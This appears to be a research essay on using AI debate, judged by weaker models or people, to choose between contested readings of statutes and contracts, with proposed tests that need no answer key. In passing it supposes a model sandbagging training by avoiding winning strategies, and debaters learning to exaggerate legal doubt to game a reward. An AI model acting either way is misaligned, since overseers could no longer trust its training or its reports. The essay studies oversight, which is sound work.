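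GPT-4's answers came closest to those of ordinary English speakers, but it still missed some points that most people seem to have noticed. In one dispute, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured covering the claim, but only 17 per cent of people agreed, presumably because paint is not water. If two debaters and a judge all read policies as GPT-4 did, they might never raise that objection. Purushothama and colleagues describe a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, in which GPT-5 with reasoning gave fairly stable answers when the wording changed, but those answers still did not match people's well. Newer models may therefore be more consistent without being closer to ordinary readers.

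Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour argue in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) that the problem would remain even if models read as well as people. They use "ambiguity collapse" to mean a model settling on one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the ways people normally argue about meaning. Asking a model whether a trampoline counts as "landscaping" assumes that there is one correct answer and that the model can supply it. Critics mostly dispute the second assumption, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues dispute the first. The model just gives a yes or no with a tidy explanation, whereas a court judge would normally compare rival definitions and defend a choice in public, where others can criticise or appeal it.

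Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how often such collapse occurs. Debate is a partial remedy because someone has to argue for the other answer. But several readings can support the same answer. If both debaters connect "the truck may stay" only with the rule's purpose, the judge will hear two readings and may conclude that there are only two.

### Could shared training fix the meaning of a founding text?

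A founding text, such as a constitution, usually comes with commentary, and AI developers also train models on their own statements of principles. If the debaters and the judge learned from the same documents, they might share one reading of the text.

The available evidence suggests that sharing a set of rules is not enough to make models interpret them the same way. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) studied how models apply the general principles that developers use in training. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the models in that study disagreed in 85 per cent of scenarios about what counted as humanity's benefit. He, Nadeem and colleagues treat such disagreement as a problem to reduce. When they rewrote ambiguous rules or told the models which method of interpretation to follow, the models became significantly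 more consistent across 5,000 scenarios based on real chatbot conversations.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that the disagreement reflects reasonable moral differences. They think it might be worse if every model agreed, because agreement would create the illusion that only one reading was correct.

Suppose the drafters of a constitution publish an official commentary that misreads one of its clauses, and developers train both debaters and the judge on that commentary. Since guidance on interpretation made models agree more often, all three might adopt the same misreading. A developer's principles could have a subtler effect. For example, one principle used in training is to prefer whatever is "less risky for humanity in the long run", which might lead the debaters and the judge to read every emergency power broadly.

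This is conjecture, since none of these studies trained models on different commentaries and compared their readings. In one test, Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned three small models separately to judge replies, and the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. However, that training gave the models practice at judging rather than a common text to learn from.

If the conjecture is right, the institution that Forethought imagines would be particularly vulnerable to a shared blind spot. Comparing a later AGI with the stored original would not reveal a misreading that both had learned from the drafters' notes.

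### Would a more varied debate help?

Choosing judges from different companies, the usual suggestion, does little to make a panel's errors more independent. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among Google's own. Mixing strong and weak models works better, since the correlation between the two groups was only 0.07. Adding five weaker judges to six leading ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. Yet a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok was still more accurate than the mixed panel, at 93.3 per cent against 91.5.

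Variety may be more useful between debaters than on a panel. A majority vote ignores what only a few members know, whereas a debater can tell the judge something its opponent doesn't know. Manrique and colleagues report that at least one of their 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but 15 independent random guessers would manage 98.7 per cent. Their other figures are more informative, and imply that on about 21 of the 305 questions, at least four models chose the right option and the majority vote was still wrong. A debate between two models that disagreed on those questions could have shown a judge the right answer, though the judge would still have had to recognise it.

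The guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only if the debaters know roughly the same things. Differences between the debaters that help them notice more readings could therefore also help one hide a flaw from the other. It may be safer to vary the judge instead. Goel and colleagues found that a strong model gained more from training on a weaker model's answers when the two made different mistakes.

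A human judge would add some variety. Kohli estimates that ten randomly chosen people are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, about twice as many as the nine models. Most people would probably notice that paint isn't water. But court judges, unlike randomly chosen people, study much the same cases and commentaries, and models learn from many of those texts too. A human judge may therefore be more likely to catch a mistake about ordinary English than a misreading that has been in the standard textbook for fifty years.

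Neither change gives anyone a reason to look for readings that nobody has noticed. A designer could reward debaters for proposing new readings, but most new readings of an old rule are bad. Suppose one in 50 is sound, and the judge accepts 80 per cent of the sound ones and 10 per cent of the rest. Out of 50 new readings, the judge would accept on average 0.8 sound ones and 4.9 unsound ones, so only about one accepted reading in seven would be sound. Rewarding only the readings that the judge accepts wouldn't change this ratio, and it would again give debaters no reason to propose readings the judge won't accept. The reward is more useful before a debate, to produce a list of possible readings for lawyers to check.

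### What if everyone agrees because they are right?

Models can also agree because they have learned how lawyers and businesses normally do things. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) took real contracts, hid a term that the parties had negotiated, and asked people and AI models to predict it from the rest of the document. Ordinary people were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59 per cent of the time, and AI models 88 per cent of the time. Models with different training kept giving the same answer, and dismissing their agreement as a shared bias would usually have been a mistake.

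The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60 per cent of the time when the parties had departed from custom. Even then, they did better than any group of people. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work, and one third from the wording of the particular contract. Those general expectations can mislead when a contract is unusual. The researchers could tell which contracts were unusual because they had the hidden term. A court filling a real gap has no such term to check, and it can't infer from the models' agreement whether these parties wanted something unusual.

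The same problem arises in the park example. Suppose nine models all assume that the council must obey its own rule. They may have learned a sound legal convention that public bodies follow the rules they make, or they may all have learned one influential author's mistake. Either would produce nine identical votes, so we can't tell from the votes which happened. We would need other evidence, such as whether courts have held councils to their own by-laws.

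## How could transfer be tested without an answer key?

Most debate experiments measure judge accuracy, the share of debates in which the judge picks the right answer. Carro and colleagues found only one exception among earlier debate experiments, and it measured how persuasive the debaters were. Nobody can compute judge accuracy for the truck on its pedestal, because that case has no answer key. Researchers can still check whether debate has some of the properties a good method of choosing between readings would need.

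### What the usual measures need

Judge accuracy can mislead even when there is an answer key. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a judge who believes whatever answer a model chooses to give. Current models are usually truthful on the questions that researchers use, so this judge would be very accurate without supervising anything. They propose measuring how much a model gains by telling the truth, which they call the agent score difference:

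ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

p(true) is the probability that the judge gives to the right answer after a model has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives to the wrong answer after a model has argued for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29, so a model does better by arguing for the right answer. A judge who believes everything gives a probability of 1 in both cases, so the difference is zero.

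In a small test on 100 school mathematics problems, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a version of this measure with a maximum of 2. Debate scored about 1.4, a judge without help 1.2, and consultancy less than 0.4.

Suppose a judge gives removal of the truck a probability of 0.8 after hearing a model argue for it, and gives the memorial 0.6 after hearing a model argue for that. The agent score difference is 0.29 if removal is right and −0.29 if the memorial is right. The experiment shows which side gets the higher score from this judge, but not whether that side is right. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that methods that do well in such experiments may work only where ground truth is available.

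### Could anyone make a safety case for a legal interpreter?

A developer makes a safety case by setting out, with evidence, why people can safely use a system for a particular purpose. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI system that does AI research inside a company. A developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Debate training has taught the system to play the game about as well as possible.
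2. A system that plays that well gives correct answers, apart from a small share of mistakes.
3. The share of mistakes stays small while the system is in use, because training continues.
4. The system cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few mistakes.

Buhl and colleagues say that nobody could make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques. Even the first claim lacks support, because a model might avoid trying certain winning strategies in training so that training does not reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues also exclude questions that involve value judgements, which would rule out many contested readings.

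The second claim would be the hardest to defend for a legal interpreter. Buhl and colleagues support it by imagining a process in which human judges rule on every line of argument and counterargument. Running this process would be impractical, but a good debate should reach the same result. The developer then has to show that the imagined process mostly reaches true answers, which requires judges who don't make large systematic errors. Researchers can measure such errors on mathematics problems with known answers, but not on whether a law's words or its purpose should govern. Where answers can't be verified, Buhl and colleagues suggest checking that human judgement looks roughly reasonable and avoids known biases, but lawyers on both sides of the truck dispute could pass that check.

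If the second claim failed, the third would too, because the continued training uses the same kind of verdicts as rewards. The fourth assumes that serious harm takes many bad actions. That may be true of an AI researcher in a closed data centre, but a party can lose its home through one wrong verdict, and later courts may have to follow that verdict. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work on alignment safety cases for paying too little attention to specific harms and how to reduce them throughout a system's life. For a court, that would mean considering whom a wrong reading hurts and whether they can appeal.

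### Agree on the method first

One substitute test keeps an answer key by using only disputes on which lawyers largely agree. Researchers could give ten lawyers a set of by-laws, instruct them to apply the dictionary meaning of every word, and keep only the disputes on which at least nine agree. A weaker judge would then decide each dispute under three conditions: alone, after a consultancy, and after a debate. Researchers could also measure whether the critic is better than the judge at these disputes, as Elasky and colleagues did for programming.

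If debate made the judge more accurate, this would show that it can help find the reading of a legal text that an agreed method requires, but not that it helps anyone choose a method. If debate didn't help even with an agreed method, there would be little reason to expect it to help when lawyers disagree.

The nearest published experiment, *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), used yes-or-no questions about Japanese statutes. For example, one article lets a guardian cancel an adult ward's transactions, except purchases of daily necessities. The question is whether the guardian may cancel such a purchase, and the answer is no. Three copies of a model, each playing a different expert, discussed each question and then voted or reached a consensus. With voting, a small Qwen model improved from 81.6 to 89.4 per cent correct, while a Llama model of similar size fell from 71.9 to 68.5.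 Longer discussions made the Qwen model less accurate.

These models cooperated, and no weaker judge chose between them. *LabourCrew* (2026) reports that several earlier systems with opposing legal roles were designed to predict case outcomes, not to interpret statutes. No published study appears to have used a weaker judge to decide adversarial debates about statutes under a fixed method.

Fixing the method doesn't remove every choice. Pruss and Allen argue that people who use a language model to find a text's ordinary meaning still have to make discretionary decisions. For the park rule, someone would have to decide whether the ordinary reader is a visitor or a council official. Keeping only disputes on which nine in ten lawyers agree would remove most cases where such a choice matters, so the results would apply mainly to easier disputes.

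### Change things that should not matter

Researchers can also test whether a verdict depends on who argues each side and who speaks first. Two debaters can argue the truck case in four ways, because either can defend the memorial and either side can begin. Running each version ten times gives 40 verdicts. Some will differ by chance, since Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that models can contradict themselves on identical questions. If the verdicts vary with the debater or the speaking order more than chance would explain, they partly reflect skill at advocacy or a lucky place in the speaking order.

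Suttle and Lillis ran such swaps on real appeals, but didn't let the advocates reply to each other. They also checked whether each judge significantly favoured one party in a case, whoever argued for it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 13 of the 15 cases, and a Qwen model with reasoning turned on did so in 7. A judge with a stable preference may have formed a view of the case, but a judge who always follows the dictionary would also pass this test perfectly. Swapping can therefore identify bad judges, but passing the test doesn't show that a judge is good.

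Consistency checks compare the verdicts in related cases. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses questions whose correct answers must be related, even if nobody knows what they are. For example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50 per cent chance of surviving the group stage. If the second figure is lower, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though we can't tell which.

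In one of their legal tests, GPT-3.5 made bail decisions for 1,560 suspects and for versions of the same suspects with better or worse criminal records. In 78 cases, it refused bail to the original suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record. GPT-3.5 is now old, but researchers can use the same method on newer models.

For the park rule, researchers could compare the truck with an identical one that has no engine. If the rule forbids the truck without an engine, it should also forbid the working one, which is at least as much a vehicle and can make at least as much noise. A judge who bans only the truck without an engine has made a mistake, whether the rule's words or its purpose should govern. Fluri and colleagues assume that a correct answer exists, but someone who agrees with Hart could still use this check, because even a court with a free choice should not choose arbitrarily.

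Researchers could count such mistakes with and without debate. A lower count with debate would suggest that it makes the judge's verdicts more coherent, while a higher count would suggest that it leads the judge into errors both sides could recognise. Fluri and colleagues tested models' direct answers, but nobody appears to have published such a count for debates about legal texts.

A judge could still be consistently wrong. The check works only when both sides agree on how the cases are related, so it could not be used to compare the truck with the tram that had a permit. And training a model to pass one check may not make it more consistent in general. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each forecasting question, serious contradictions between a question and its opposite fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but contradictions between different wordings of the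 same question rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent. Developers should therefore keep some checks out of training.

### Hide a reading and see whether debate finds it

A consistent judge may still miss the best reading. To test for this, researchers can take a reading that lawyers already know, remove it from the case materials, and see whether the debaters rediscover it.

In the truck case, the file might contain the rule, the council's minutes, decisions from other towns and a lawyer's memo. The memo gives three readings: the words govern, the purpose governs, or the rule binds visitors but not the council. The researchers delete the third reading from the memo, along with a decision that adopted it. They leave the council's approval of the memorial and the rule's heading, "Conduct of visitors", in the file as clues.

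The researchers then run debates and consultancies using this file and ask a single model to list every plausible reading. Lawyers who don't know what the researchers removed mark which readings appear and how the judge responds to them.

| What happens to the third reading | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Neither debater mentions it | The debaters share a blind spot, or the reward discourages the argument |
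| A debater raises it but the judge does not address it | The debaters can find the reading, but the judge gives it too little attention |
| A debater raises it and the judge gives reasons for accepting or rejecting it | Debate can recover a missing reading and get it considered |
| It appears just as often in the single model's list | The model can find the reading without an opponent |

The lawyers should also count the unsound readings, since a debater could find the hidden reading by suggesting everything it can think of. If the third reading appeared in 50 per cent of debates and 35 per cent of consultancies, the researchers would need about 170 of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. AI debates are cheap enough to make this practical, but 170 debates about one truck would be weak evidence about other disputes, so it would be better to run a few debates on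 each of many disputes.

A real experiment should not use the park rule, because the argument between Hart and Fuller is almost certainly in the models' training data. Deleting a reading from the file does not remove what a model learned about it in training. Researchers could instead use a recent by-law and a reading that lawyers first published after the model's training ended. Or they could train a small model on text that omits the reading, which would be more expensive but give them more control.

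Suttle and Lillis withheld the real case's arguments from some advocates, but they measured how often those advocates won, not whether they rediscovered the arguments. Nobody appears to have run the full test. It would cover only readings that some lawyer had already found, so even a pass would not show how many good readings everyone has missed.

### Compare the verdicts with those of other models and lawyers

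Another test is to have human lawyers and models from several families judge the same debates. Agreement between model families is weak evidence that a verdict is right, because their errors are correlated. If the judges disagree, a court would at least know that the outcome depends on which judge it uses.

The result of comparing models with people depends on which people the researchers choose. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared people's and models' answers to 25 legal questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers were broadly similar to people's, but varied less and appeared more favourable to governments and corporations. The two groups' answers differed significantly on 19 questions, though most differences were small.

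In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that had earlier been used with students and professional judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o and the students responded to precedent but not to sympathy, whereas the professional judges responded to sympathy. A model could therefore pass a comparison with students and fail one with professional judges, and neither result would show who was reading the law correctly.

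*Caveat Lector* (2024) makes a similar point about lawyers, who may give different answers because they understand the law differently. Comparing the spread of the AI judge's verdicts with the spread of lawyers' answers would therefore be more informative than looking for one matching answer. If lawyers split 55 to 45 on the truck but the AI judge orders its removal after every debate, the judge's verdicts conceal a real disagreement. A matching split would show that the judge reflects legal opinion, but not that it has good reasons in any particular case.

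Researchers could also show the same debates to AI judges and to senior lawyers or court judges, then swap the debaters and see whose verdicts change more. AI judges that were no easier to sway would be no worse in this respect than the people who now decide such cases, but a court would have reason not to use them if they were much easier to sway. Suttle and Lillis call for a comparison with such experts, but no published study appears to have made one using AI debates about legal texts.

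### Wait for a court to decide

Some disputes eventually receive an authoritative answer. Researchers could run debates about pending appeals, record each debate's verdict and compare it with the court's later decision. The appeals would need to be pending because a model may have learned the outcome of an older case in training.

Suttle and Lillis's data allow a rough comparison with the real outcomes. When the advocates had seen only the facts, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, at their higher reasoning settings, significantly favoured one party 36 times across the 15 appeals. The favoured party was the real winner 17 times, about what guessing would give. But these appeals were split decisions, so this doesn't show that the models misread the law.

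A court's decision has authority, but that does not prove its reading was right. If debate brought a debate judge's verdicts closer to later court decisions, it would help predict what courts do, which would be useful to someone deciding whether to sue. If the verdicts didn't match the decisions, the debate judge might have misread the law, the court might have misread it, or the case might have had no right answer.

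The judges' written opinions may be a more useful check on the debate than the outcome of the case. After the ruling, researchers could list the points on which the majority and the dissenting judges relied, then count how many the debaters had raised. If the debaters missed the majority's main point, they did not give the case a full hearing, even if the AI judge chose the winning party. No published study appears to have checked debates on pending appeals against either the outcomes or the opinions.

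### Report the disagreement instead of a winner

The judge of a debate about a contested reading could report which readings survived, what each depends on and how much lawyers would probably disagree, instead of naming a winner. In the truck case, the judge might say that the truck must go if the rule's wording governs, but may stay if the rule's purpose governs or if the rule does not bind the council. The judge might also estimate that about 60 in 100 lawyers would order the truck's removal.

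Researchers can check that last figure by asking lawyers. If 55 in 100 would order removal, the estimate is 5 points off, while a judge who said 95 would be 40 points off. The survey provides an answer key for how much lawyers disagree, though not for what the rule means. Checking the figure would also stop a judge from presenting a nearly even choice as one the law clearly settles.

The drawback is that a court must still decide whether the memorial goes up. Eric Posner, one of the researchers behind *Judge AI*, thinks a person should do this in close cases. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he would rather have a person toss the coin, so that people can argue over the result. But a busy court judge might choose the reading with 60 per cent support, and the court would then be deciding by opinion poll even if nobody had agreed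 that it should.

Parties could also exploit this format, because someone with a weak case would only need to keep their reading on the list rather than win the debate. A debater rewarded for that would learn to make clear rules look doubtful. Designers could discourage this by polling lawyers on a random sample of disputes and penalising debaters who exaggerated the disagreement.
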